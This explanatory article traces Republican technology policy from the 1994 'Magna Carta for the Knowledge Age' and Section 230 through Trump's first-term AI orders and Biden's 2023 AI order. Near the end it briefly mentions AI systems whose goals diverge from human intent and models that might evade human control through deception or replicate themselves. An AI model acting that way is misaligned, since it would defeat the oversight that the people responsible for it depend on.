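# Republican positions on AI and the Trump administration's approach to technology regulation

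## Republican technology policy before 2016

The Republican Party has held the US presidency, under Donald Trump, and majorities in both houses of Congress since January 2025. Its members disagree about artificial intelligence (AI). Some oppose almost any regulation of AI companies, while others want the law to protect workers and children, or judge every proposal by its effect on the rivalry with China. From the mid-1990s until about 2016, the party was more united on technology. It favored letting new products onto the market first and regulating only where harm appeared. A fairly small circle of legislators, congressional staff and think-tank scholars developed this approach for the internet, and it became the starting point for the party's later disputes over AI.

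### How the United States makes rules for AI

Congress can regulate AI by statute. Both houses must pass the bill and the president must sign it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority can rarely pass one alone. Repealing a statute requires the same steps. Federal agencies can also issue rules, but only within the powers a statute gives them, and normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Courts can strike down an agency's rule, and the agency's next leaders can repeal it through the same procedure used to issue it.

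A president can act without a vote in Congress by signing an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. An order affects private companies only where existing law already gives the government power over them, and the next president can revoke any order, including Trump's, with a signature. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Adam Thierer, a think-tank scholar and one of the most prolific free-market writers on innovation policy, had told the Washington Examiner, in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, that Biden's White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree."

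States can also pass AI laws, and several are large enough markets that a company may follow one state's rule everywhere. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, set one national rule and forbid any other, or forbid state rules without putting a federal rule in their place. A president cannot cancel a state law without authority from the Constitution or a statute. Preemption is awkward for Republicans in particular because the party has long defended both an open national market and the right of states to govern themselves.

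### Gingrich, cyberspace and the laws of 1996

In November 1994 Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years, and Newt Gingrich of Georgia became Speaker. Gingrich admired the futurist Alvin Toffler, and his allies ran the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank devoted to the coming digital economy. Its president, Jeffrey Eisenach, had run Gingrich's political action committee. Three months before the election the foundation issued a manifesto subtitled "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age." Its four named authors were Toffler, the newsletter editor Esther Dyson, the writer George Gilder and George Keyworth, who had been Ronald Reagan's science adviser.

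Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994), in *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, divided economic history into three waves: farming, mass industry, and an economy in which usable knowledge is the main resource. They thought American regulation belonged to the second wave and was slowing the third. Their economic argument distinguished static competition, in which many firms sell much the same product and drive its price down, from dynamic competition, in which a new technology displaces the old one. Static competition might produce faster horses, they wrote, while dynamic competition produced the automobile. Their evidence was the computer industry, where IBM had over half the world market in 1980 before start-ups selling personal computers overtook it, a change no official had planned. They argued that rules fixing prices and limiting entry make sense for a natural monopoly, but keep rivals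 out once competition becomes technically possible.

"Cyberspace and the American Dream" called for antitrust law to replace price and entry regulation in telecommunications as rapidly as possible, clear property rights in cyberspace, and faster tax write-offs for equipment that quickly becomes obsolete. The manifesto is less libertarian than its reputation. It expected government to shrink by perhaps half, but it also said the transition would require more government activity than at any time since the New Deal, and that getting out of the way would not be enough. It endorsed the Clinton administration's goal of "reinventing government" but doubted that the administration would achieve it.

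The new majority's other early decision on technology was to close Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which since 1972 had employed its own scientists and analysts to study new technologies for members of both parties. Republicans had promised to cut the cost of Congress, and in 1995 they withdrew the office's funding, saving about $20 million a year. They argued that members could get the same advice from universities, the National Academies and other congressional agencies. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led the attempt to save the office. Congress lost a permanent staff whose job was to study technologies before anyone had proposed laws about them. That loss matters more to people who think some dangers have to be seen early than to those who think early official forecasts are mostly wrong.

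In February 1996 Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, the first major revision of communications law in more than sixty years. It let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets, much as the manifesto had called for, but left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) with a far larger role than the manifesto proposed. The Act also contained Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

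Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote Section 230. In *Section 230*, Cox (2022) traced the law partly to a line of New York court rulings. The courts had held that a website was not liable for its users' posts if it left them alone, but could be liable for whatever it missed if it enforced rules of conduct. Companies were therefore safest allowing anything. Cox also traced the law to a bill by James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, that would have made it a crime to post "indecent" material where anyone under 18 could see it. The Senate adopted an amended version in June 1995 by 84 votes to 16. According to a study that Cox cites, more than half of the senators who voted for it had no internet connection.

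Cox chaired the House Republican Policy Committee and sat on the House committee handling the telecommunications bill. The alternative he and Wyden wrote placed liability on the person who creates illegal content. A platform would be liable only if it helped create the content, and it could remove material it objected to without losing that protection. Techdirt's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020) gives the House vote as 420 to 4. Negotiators then included both measures in the final Act because 84 senators had already backed Exon's. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997 but left Section 230 in place.

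In Section 230, Congress declared a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" and barred claims under state law that are inconsistent with the section. The law is thus an early case of preemption on behalf of a young industry, and Republicans and Democrats passed it together. In 1995, Cox said its purpose was for government to "get out of the way" and let parents and individuals take control, in remarks reprinted by the radio station WFMD.

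Most of this was bipartisan. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce had as its first principle that the private sector should lead. In Timothy B. Lee's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, an interview with Lee and Dean Ball, Askonas, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America, traced the free internet to the Clinton years and to laws that both parties supported. He added that technology had never been a core issue for Republicans. That helps explain how a few specialists could set the party's position for two decades, and it is a reason to doubt that the rest of the party held that position deeply. The Exon vote also suggests that support was shallow. Republicans had 54 Senate seats and only 16 senators voted no, so at least 38 Republicans voted for federal control of online speech when the subject was children and pornography.

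### Net neutrality and the platforms of 2012 and 2016

Republicans and Democrats disagreed over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike and may not slow down a rival's video service or charge for priority delivery. Its supporters, mostly Democrats, argued that competition could not be relied on to restrain providers because many households have only one or two available. Republicans argued that such rules discourage firms from building networks, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was claiming a power Congress had not given it.

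A party platform is a nonbinding statement of the positions that delegates agree on at the convention every four years. The 2008 Republican platform mentioned the internet only a handful of times, mainly to oppose online gambling and internet taxes and to support pursuing online predators, according to the Benton Institute's *We Believe in America, Telecommunications, and the Internet* (2012). The 2012 platform gave the internet its own heading. According to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2012*, former governor Bob McDonnell of Virginia chaired the committee that wrote it. One of his two co-chairs was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who sat on the House commerce committee and later moved to the Senate.

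In that document, the Republican Party praised the internet as "uniquely free from government intervention" and promised not to apply old regulations to new services. It described the 1996 Act as badly out of date and accused the FCC of trying to manage telecommunications like a railroad. The comparison had some historical basis, since the FCC had inherited its jurisdiction over telecommunications from a body that Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. Delegates also opposed handing control of the internet to any intergovernmental organization. The parties hardly differed on this, and The Hill's *GOP platform adopts Internet freedom plank* reported that technology trade associations had lobbied both of them for such language. The Democrats' own internet freedom plank, as Next TV's *Dems Commit to Unfettered Internet* described it, included a privacy bill of rights and a mechanism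 to let users refuse tracking, whereas Republicans wanted personal data protected from government and otherwise trusted the private sector. Mitchell (2012), in *The GOP's vision of a free Internet*, objected that Republicans meant freedom from government regulation and offered nothing against concentrated corporate power. This was a fair description of the Republican position, and many Republicans raised the same objection within a few years.

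In February 2015 the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to regulate internet access under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934, the part written for telephone companies. The two dissenters, Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly, had both worked as Republican staff in Congress. Pai became Trump's first FCC chairman and led the repeal of the net neutrality rules in 2017. Democrats restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Over those ten years, neither side secured a statute or a lasting policy, which suggests that agency rules may not last without legislation.

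The 2016 Republican platform was angrier, warning that the survival of the internet was at risk and that the "gravest peril originates in the White House." This referred to Barack Obama's support for the Title II rules and his decision to give up American control of the internet's root zone, the master list behind web addresses. Under the heading "Regulation: The Quiet Tyranny," the delegates asked that both houses of Congress approve any costly new rule, that each new rule be matched by the removal of one of equal weight, and that Congress consider a yearly cap on what agencies could impose. These proposals were distinctively Republican, since a Clinton Democrat might share the party's hopes for the internet but not its view that regulatory agencies were a danger in themselves. Even so, the delegates allowed that sensible regulations "can prevent the strong from exploiting the weak," and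 they wanted an internet where neither government nor service providers picked winners. Roslyn Layton of the American Enterprise Institute, in an article that the Institute for Policy Innovation reproduced, thought the platform was not clearly for or against net neutrality and that the real problem was Title II.

The technology planks of the 2016 Republican platform covered the sharing economy and internet-connected devices but did not mention AI. They remained official party policy for eight years because in 2020 the Republican National Committee reaffirmed the platform instead of writing a new one, as the National Security Archive records.

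### The argument for permissionless innovation

Thierer gave the fullest defense of this policy, and he had worked at most of the institutions that promoted it. He had been at the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute and had been president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation before he joined the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a research center that promotes market-oriented policy. He took the phrase "permissionless innovation" from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who had used it to explain the network's economic success.

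Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, began with a choice between two defaults. Inventors must either show that a product is safe before they release it, which he identified with the precautionary principle, or be free to release it unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. His first reason for preferring the second default is that nobody can know in advance what benefits a ban will prevent. Until 1989 the government prohibited commercial use of the internet, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over the internet's predecessor was illegal. The officials responsible probably meant well, but they could not have imagined online commerce or search engines, so the benefits they had held back became visible only after the prohibition ended. Thierer drew here on the nineteenth-century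 French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and unseen effects of a policy.

His second reason is that people learn to live with a technology by using it and making some mistakes, and they adapt through new habits and norms as well as technical fixes. A government that plans for every worst case prevents this learning, he argues, and so never finds out which fears were justified. The result is fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

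Existing law still applies to technologies that have no special regulator. People injured by a product can sue, and prosecutors can bring fraud cases. Thierer preferred this kind of targeted enforcement, above all through the common law that judges develop case by case, because it deals with harms that have happened rather than guesses about future ones. He also relied on education, social pressure and industry self-regulation.

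Economists call it capture when an industry's established firms come to steer the agency that regulates them, often against newcomers. In the expanded edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) offers more examples of this than theory, citing taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft, and New York's demands for data on people who rented out their homes through Airbnb. He concludes from all this that anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should bear the burden of proof. Republicans made the general claim in their 2016 platform, where they complained of financial regulation "that protects the large at the cost of the small."

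The internet supports his argument well, but it may be an unrepresentative example, because companies or courts could later correct most of what went wrong online in its first twenty years. The reasoning about unseen effects also applies to the benefits of regulation, since people don't see the disasters that rules prevent. Trial and error requires that society survive the error in good enough shape to learn from it, and some harms cannot be corrected afterward. A lawsuit for damages would not remedy an engineered epidemic, for example. The objection is that if a technology could do harm on that scale, waiting for evidence of harm means waiting until it is too late to act on it.

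Thierer added a section on when precaution makes sense, which he wrote was the main question readers had asked him about the first edition. He accepted government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas, and wrote that precaution may be right where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. For such cases he suggested an "anti-catastrophe principle" in place of the broader precautionary principle. Even then he wanted officials to compare costs and benefits first, because precautions carry their own dangers. He quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the folly of averting one catastrophe by steps that create the risk of another.

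How this test applies to AI depends on how many of the five conditions a risk must meet. The catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers, such as losing control of a highly capable system, would be irreversible by definition, but in 2016 few people thought them probable and almost nobody thought them immediate. If a risk must meet all five conditions, which is the natural reading of Thierer's text, a small chance of a distant disaster never qualifies, however large the disaster. Readers who weigh the size of a loss against its probability will find that too strict. Thierer would answer that almost any invention can inspire predictions of catastrophe, and that a government acting on them would have stopped much progress for nothing. The disagreement is partly about evidence, which can change, so a free-market Republican who came to believe that a particular AI danger was probable and near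 could support rules against it without rejecting anything in Thierer's book.

Thierer later applied the same default to AI. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published on Technology Liberation Front, a blog for writers who share his views, he cited nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation as fields where, in the words of the writer J. Storrs Hall, "regulation clobbered the learning curve." By 2025 he was proposing a pause on state AI laws. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, the researchers Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object that supporters of this approach portray precaution as hatred of machines, when it only means acting on a possible harm before it is fully proven.

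### The first Senate hearing on AI

On November 30, 2016, three weeks after Trump's first election, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in the Senate commerce committee's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. The committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) cited an October report on AI from Obama's White House, which made 23 recommendations, so the starting point was nonpartisan. With no Office of Technology Assessment to brief them, the senators heard from five outside experts, including researchers from Microsoft, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, and Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, then a year-old nonprofit.

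When Sen. Ted Cruz chaired the first congressional hearing on AI, he became the first leading free-market Republican to set out a view of it in Congress, and he focused mostly on opportunity and national rivalry. In his opening statement, he compared AI to the assembly line and the invention of flight, and cited a forecast that it could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 (full text in Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). He expected that Congress would have to consider jobs and privacy, but his warning was about "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and other governments, which he thought could harm national security. He neither proposed a law nor argued against one. The Register (2016) described the hearing as being about how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors.

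During questions, Cruz mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI researchers were "summoning the demon." The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that the witnesses saw no imminent threat. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon described the systems of the day as "idiot savants" at best, able to handle only narrow kinds of data. But all of the witnesses thought work on the problem should start now.

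Brockman made the most specific requests, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*. He asked for public contests to measure progress and more federal money for basic research. The government's unclassified spending on AI was then about $1.1 billion a year. He also wanted the government to monitor the whole field and try to predict when important applications would arrive. He told the senators that the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and that the country was still dealing with the consequences, so industry and government should coordinate on AI safety early. He cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a research agenda that OpenAI staff had written with colleagues at Google, Stanford and Berkeley.

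Research grants and measurement restrict nobody, so a Republican could favor all of these requests while keeping to free-market principles and agreeing with everything in Thierer's book. By 2023, chatbots had made AI regulation a subject of active debate, and Cruz was the senior Republican on the full commerce committee. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, a statement for another AI hearing, he cautioned against letting fear of a new technology produce a "new regulatory superstructure" that would hold back inventors and make the country less competitive against China.

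## The turn against large technology companies, 2016 to 2022

In their 2016 platform, Republicans named the White House and the regulatory agencies as the main threats to a free internet. Four years later, many of them worried more about Google, Facebook and Twitter. They complained most about content moderation, which means removing, labeling or demoting users' posts. In May 2016, the technology site Gizmodo had reported claims by former Facebook contractors that colleagues kept conservative stories out of Facebook's trending news list. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate in April 2018, Cruz spent his time pressing him on whether the company was politically neutral.

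Democrats were also falling out with the companies in these years. In his interview with Lee and Ball, Askonas gave three reasons why the old alliance between Democrats and Silicon Valley broke down. First, investors had moved into industries with far more regulation than software. Second, populists on the left had begun to criticize technology billionaires like any others. Third, after Trump's election and the Brexit vote, people in Washington, universities and the press grew skeptical of social media and pressed the companies to act in ways that suited their own politics. Lee thought the press had simply begun to treat technology companies with the suspicion it shows oil and drug companies. It took a series of confrontations in 2020 and 2021 to make a Republican Party so wary of regulators want one for Facebook.

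### The quarrel over content moderation

In May 2020 Twitter attached fact-checks to two tweets in which Trump made false claims about voting by mail. Two days later he signed an executive order, according to Business Insider's *Read the full executive order about social media companies* (2020). In the order, *Preventing Online Censorship* (White House, 2020), he described the large platforms as a modern public square and argued that companies that suppress opinions they dislike "ought to be viewed and treated as content creators."

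Trump's legal argument concerned two paragraphs of Section 230. Under the first, nobody may treat a website as the publisher of its users' posts. The second protects a site from lawsuits over material it removes in good faith. Trump wanted the Federal Communications Commission to clarify whether a site that removed posts for reasons outside the second paragraph could also lose the protection of the first, which would let people sue it as they would a newspaper. He also told agencies to report their advertising spending on the platforms, and told the attorney general to draft a federal bill and model state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to consider acting against companies whose moderation contradicted their own published policies. By then, the White House had gathered more than 16,000 complaints of political bias through an online form.

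Most of this amounted to requests, since both commissions had considerable independence. The Commerce Department filed the petition that Trump had ordered, but the FCC never adopted a rule, and Biden revoked the order in May 2021. The order was still a reversal for Republicans. In 2015 the commission's Republicans, Pai and O'Rielly, had objected to using an old statute to claim new powers over internet providers. Trump now wanted the commission to reinterpret a statute to act against websites. O'Rielly said publicly in July 2020 that the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and within days Trump withdrew O'Rielly's nomination for another term. The Senate then confirmed Nathan Simington, who had worked on the petition at the Commerce Department.

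Supporters of the order argued that Section 230 is a privilege newspapers do not have, and that Congress granted it to encourage open debate and the removal of indecent material. If a few very large companies used it to suppress lawful political opinions, they reasoned, the government could attach conditions to it without regulating anyone's business. Free-market Republicans answered that a company has its own right to choose what it publishes. They also saw any federal test of political balance as a return of the fairness doctrine, a rule for broadcasters that Ronald Reagan's FCC had abolished in 1987.

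In October 2020 the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google for illegally maintaining monopolies in search and search advertising. Google handled almost 90 percent of American searches. The government alleged that Google used contracts to protect this share, paying Apple to make it the default search engine in Safari and forbidding some phone makers to preinstall a competitor. The profits, the government said, paid for further contracts, which kept rivals too small to compete. Google replied that people used it because they chose to. WHYY's *Justice Dept. files landmark antitrust case against Google* (2020) reported that all eleven states had Republican attorneys general, while several other states held off on joining.

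Attorney General William Barr and his deputy presented the case against Google entirely as a competition issue, and the deputy compared it to the government's suits against AT&T in 1974 and Microsoft in 1998. A free-market Republican could support it on those grounds, since the 1994 manifesto had also relied on antitrust law. A federal judge ruled against Google in August 2024.

On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. PBS reported that Twitter suspended his account for 12 hours after he posted a video repeating false claims of election fraud and praising the rioters. Facebook then banned him indefinitely, and a day later Twitter removed him permanently, citing "the risk of further incitement of violence" (quoted in Poynter, 2021). Many conservatives moved to Parler, a small competitor with looser rules, but within days Apple and Google dropped its app and Amazon stopped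 hosting it. Free-market Republicans had often told people unhappy with Twitter to start their own platform, and Parler's removal made that advice sound unconvincing. Parler found another host about a month later.

Florida and Texas passed laws restricting platform moderation that same year, to stop what their legislators saw as the stifling of conservative voices, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court orders new review of Florida, Texas social media laws* (2024). Florida set daily fines for platforms that banned candidates for office, and Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Both states also required platforms to explain each post's removal to the user, according to the Supreme Court's summary in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-First Amendment-Speech-Internet-Social Media*. Republicans had helped write a 1996 federal law that kept states from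 imposing their own liability rules on websites, a power that two of the largest Republican states were now claiming.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged both laws, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. But the majority indicated that the laws probably violate the First Amendment where they force platforms to change how they curate users' feeds, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Finds First Amendment Barriers to TX and FL Social Media* explained. Three Republican appointees, John Roberts, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, joined Elena Kagan's opinion in full, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. The other three Republican appointees signed a separate opinion by Samuel Alito, which AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas*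 (2024) described as reading more like a dissent in places.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) had long favored light regulation. McGarry (2024), in *Supreme Court Comes Out Strong for Online Free Speech*, written for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, likewise called the Supreme Court's ruling a good day for free speech. The older free-market groups had therefore kept their position throughout the dispute, in opposition to Republican governors.

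### New conservative voices on technology

Josh Hawley of Missouri became the best-known Republican critic of the companies. As the state's attorney general he opened an investigation of Google in 2017, and he entered the Senate in January 2019. His first major bill would have taken Section 230 protection from the largest platforms unless they convinced the Federal Trade Commission that they moderated content without political bias. Another bill would have banned features such as infinite scrolling, which he thought companies designed to be addictive. In 2021 he proposed banning acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. Hawley wanted federal officials to supervise speech rules, product design and corporate size, a much larger role than most Republicans had accepted for any industry. He later took the same approach to AI.

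Oren Cass, who had advised Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, founded the think tank American Compass in 2020 and focused mainly on work and industry. He argued that Republicans had mistaken free markets for an end in themselves, and that a good economy is one in which ordinary workers can support families. He wanted tariffs, public support for manufacturing and more bargaining power for workers. Someone who accepts that argument will consider AI's effect on jobs before its effect on output.

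The Heritage Foundation changed more, because it had helped make the older policy. By early 2022 Kara Frederick, a former Facebook employee who ran its technology center, was calling for narrower immunity under Section 230 and tougher antitrust enforcement against the largest companies. Heritage still opposed most regulation of business, but it had come to make an exception for the big platforms, arguing that they were using private power against conservatives, often at the urging of officials.

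The Lincoln Network, which became the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023, was friendlier to the industry. Its founders set it up in 2014 to connect conservatives and libertarians in Silicon Valley with Washington. Its staff were more interested in making government competent than in punishing platforms. They wanted agencies to hire more technologists and Congress to rebuild the kind of expertise it lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

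Askonas is a senior fellow there. He told Lee that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation could do useful work on technical AI safety, which is research into building systems that do what their users intend. He opposed any wider framework for controlling AI as a technology, citing nuclear power regulation as an example of where that leads. His position gives government a smaller role than most AI safety advocates want, but it does not reject government involvement in principle.

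### The first Trump administration's AI policy

While Trump was attacking Twitter, his officials were writing AI policy in much the same spirit as the 2016 platform. In February 2019 he launched the American AI Initiative with the White House order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Agencies that paid for research had to treat AI as a priority and report each year how much they planned to spend on it. Other agencies had to open more federal data to researchers and give AI projects priority on government supercomputers. NIST had 180 days to plan the government's part in setting technical standards. The order provided no new money, which only Congress can appropriate, and American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) noted that research and education funding levels remained unsettled.

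In the order, Trump departed from the free-trade side of the older tradition by asking his national security adviser for a plan, possibly classified, to protect the American lead in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations." The 1994 manifesto had hardly considered that a foreign government might be the main rival. Cruz had made that point at his 2016 hearing, and Trump made it part of federal policy.

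The same order required the Office of Management and Budget to tell federal agencies how to regulate AI in the private sector. The final memo was due in August 2019 but appeared in November 2020, after Trump had lost the election. In the memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), budget director Russell Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard." This was close to Thierer's argument for permissionless innovation.

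Vought told agencies to ask first whether existing rules already covered the problem, and then whether a voluntary standard, a pilot program or a waiver from current rules would work better than a new rule. An agency that still wanted to regulate had to weigh costs against benefits and compare the AI system with whatever it would replace. A driving system that crashes occasionally might pass this test if human drivers crash more often. Vought also told agencies that they could in some circumstances use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that prevented a national market. Republicans fought over that question in Congress five years later.

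Vought, the conservative budget director who signed the memo, took the dangers of AI more seriously than its opening suggests. He accepted narrow rules for specific, identifiable risks, and wanted stricter treatment where failure would do more harm. In a technical appendix he warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent," which fairly describes what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem. However, he confined the guidance to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and left agencies without instructions for a general-purpose model. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the document reasoned and its scope reasonable, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation. Agencies had until May 2021 to submit plans for following it, which left the work to Biden's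 appointees, and most agencies never published one.

Trump was stricter about the government's own use of AI. In December 2020 he signed the executive order *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), which set nine principles for civilian agencies. Among other things, their systems had to be accurate, secure and understandable to experts, and agencies had to test them regularly and be able to switch off any that did not work as intended. Each agency had to list its uses of AI every year, publish the list as far as the law allowed, and fix or retire systems that broke the principles. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or AI built into ordinary commercial products. A free-market Republican would consider it consistent to limit what officials may do with AI while leaving companies alone.

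In Congress, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced the National AI Initiative Act in March 2020, and Representative Kendra Horn, also a Democrat, got it into that year's defense bill, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage of AI Initiative* (2020). The Act created a White House office for AI and required a strategic plan that agencies must revise at least every three years. *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the Act's text in the United States Code, directs an outside advisory committee to report on "progress toward artificial general intelligence," among many other topics. Another section told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in 2023. The initiative ends after ten years unless Congress renews it.

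The Act placed no duties on AI companies. CNAS (2020), a national security think tank, called it the closest thing to a national AI strategy that Congress had formally endorsed. *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (Inside Global Tech, 2021) described it as the most substantial federal law on AI up to that time. Trump vetoed the defense bill that contained the Act, for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected to Congress's failure to repeal Section 230, the renaming of military bases, and limits on withdrawing troops (Congressional Record, 2020). Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, and the Act took effect partly because most Republicans would not give up a defense bill over Section 230.

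### How far the older tradition declined

By the 2020s many conservatives considered the free-market approach outdated. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a 2026 New Atlantis essay on the split between technology investors and social conservatives, describes the belief that government is the problem and not the solution as "somewhat dated." The record of appointments, money, party platforms and votes in Congress is more mixed.

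The people in charge of AI policy changed little. Michael Kratsios, who helped lead it as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, returned in 2025 as director of the White House science office, and Vought returned to the budget office the same year. Askonas told Lee in December 2024 that Kratsios and Josh Steinman, who had handled cybersecurity at the White House, had been effective in the first term, and that he expected more continuity than people appreciated. Grant reported in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* that Kratsios, while out of office, had told a House committee that AI for medical diagnosis should face stricter testing than a program that recommends films, a position consistent with Vought's memo.

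Kratsios is imperfect evidence for the older tradition, though, because he came to government from the investment firm of Peter Thiel, an early Trump supporter, rather than from a free-market think tank. The break was clear at the FCC, where O'Rielly lost his seat and Brendan Carr, who had backed the 2020 order, became chairman in 2025.

Money is the hardest of the four to judge because American think tanks do not have to disclose their donors. Google disclosed that it had supported the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, both strongly free-market, while Heritage turned away money from Google and Facebook. American Compass received early support from the Hewlett Foundation, a large funder better known for backing liberal causes. Critics of the free-market position therefore found funding, but that is not evidence that Cato, Mercatus or AEI lost theirs, and all three continued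 to publish on technology.

The party platforms are weak evidence of continuity. Republicans reaffirmed the 2016 text in 2020 after the pandemic had disrupted their convention, so nobody had to defend it against Hawley's alternative. In their new 2024 platform, they attacked Biden's AI order for hindering innovation and promised, in the words Grant quotes, AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The complaint about innovation could have been made in 2012, but the mention of free speech reflects the party's quarrel with online platforms.

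Votes are better evidence because members had to choose, but the defense bill is a poor test. House Republicans supported it by 140 to 40 on December 8, 2020. Defense One's *House Votes to Override Trump's Defense Authorization Veto* (2020) reports that three weeks later they voted 109 to 66 to override the veto, and quotes Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the armed services committee, telling the House, "Not a comma has changed." The drop in support therefore reflects loyalty to Trump more than views on internet law. Axios' *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill* (2021) reported that several Republicans wanted to repeal Section 230 but thought a defense bill was the wrong place to do it. Mitch McConnell, the Senate leader, tied repeal to larger pandemic relief checks and an election fraud commission, which Democrats would not accept as a package.

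In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on an antitrust bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Five of its eleven Republicans, including Hawley and Cruz, supported the bill, and the other six opposed it. That September, 39 House Republicans voted for a milder bill to raise the fees for reviewing large mergers, and nearly 170 voted against it. Most Republicans in Congress, then, still resisted new powers over business, even when the targets were companies they disliked.

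Republicans were more willing to act on issues involving children or sexual exploitation, as they had been with Exon's bill in 1995. In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 to allow lawsuits over sex trafficking, and Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican senator to vote no. By July 2025, when 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Republicans were no longer united by their habit of leaving new technology alone.

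This evidence suggests that free-market Republicans lost the argument over social media but kept their hold on AI policy through 2022, when few voters cared about AI. They also gained allies who shared only some of their aims. *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade*, a 2025 Washington Examiner column, contrasts the technology investors around Trump with the Cato Institute's belief in peaceful international trade. These investors wanted deregulation at home, but many also favored a more nationalist economic policy and close ties between technology companies and the military.

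The quarrel with the platforms may have influenced AI policy most through the lesson Republican lawmakers drew from it. Askonas told Lee that the lawmakers' strongest motive for acting on AI was regret over social media and a wish to make up for lost time, especially on censorship and children's safety. He thought the risk of human extinction persuaded very few of them.

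## Biden's AI order and the 2024 Republican campaign

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year presidents and senators wanted to act on AI. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broadest federal action on AI up to then. Less than five weeks later, Trump promised to cancel it, and Republicans put that promise in their platform in July 2024. Republicans said that Biden had exceeded his powers, that the order would slow innovation and force left-wing ideas on the technology, and that rules like his helped the largest companies. These complaints concern different parts of the order, and some are much better founded than others.

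### What Biden ordered

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of Biden's order in the Federal Register, mostly directs agencies to write guidelines and reports by fixed dates, on subjects from workplace surveillance to patient safety. Only a small part puts duties on AI companies. Biden instructed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The term means a general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Vought's 2020 memo had left out general-purpose models.

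The order required companies to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from interference. They also had to report who held a model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model, and the order gave officials no new power to block either.

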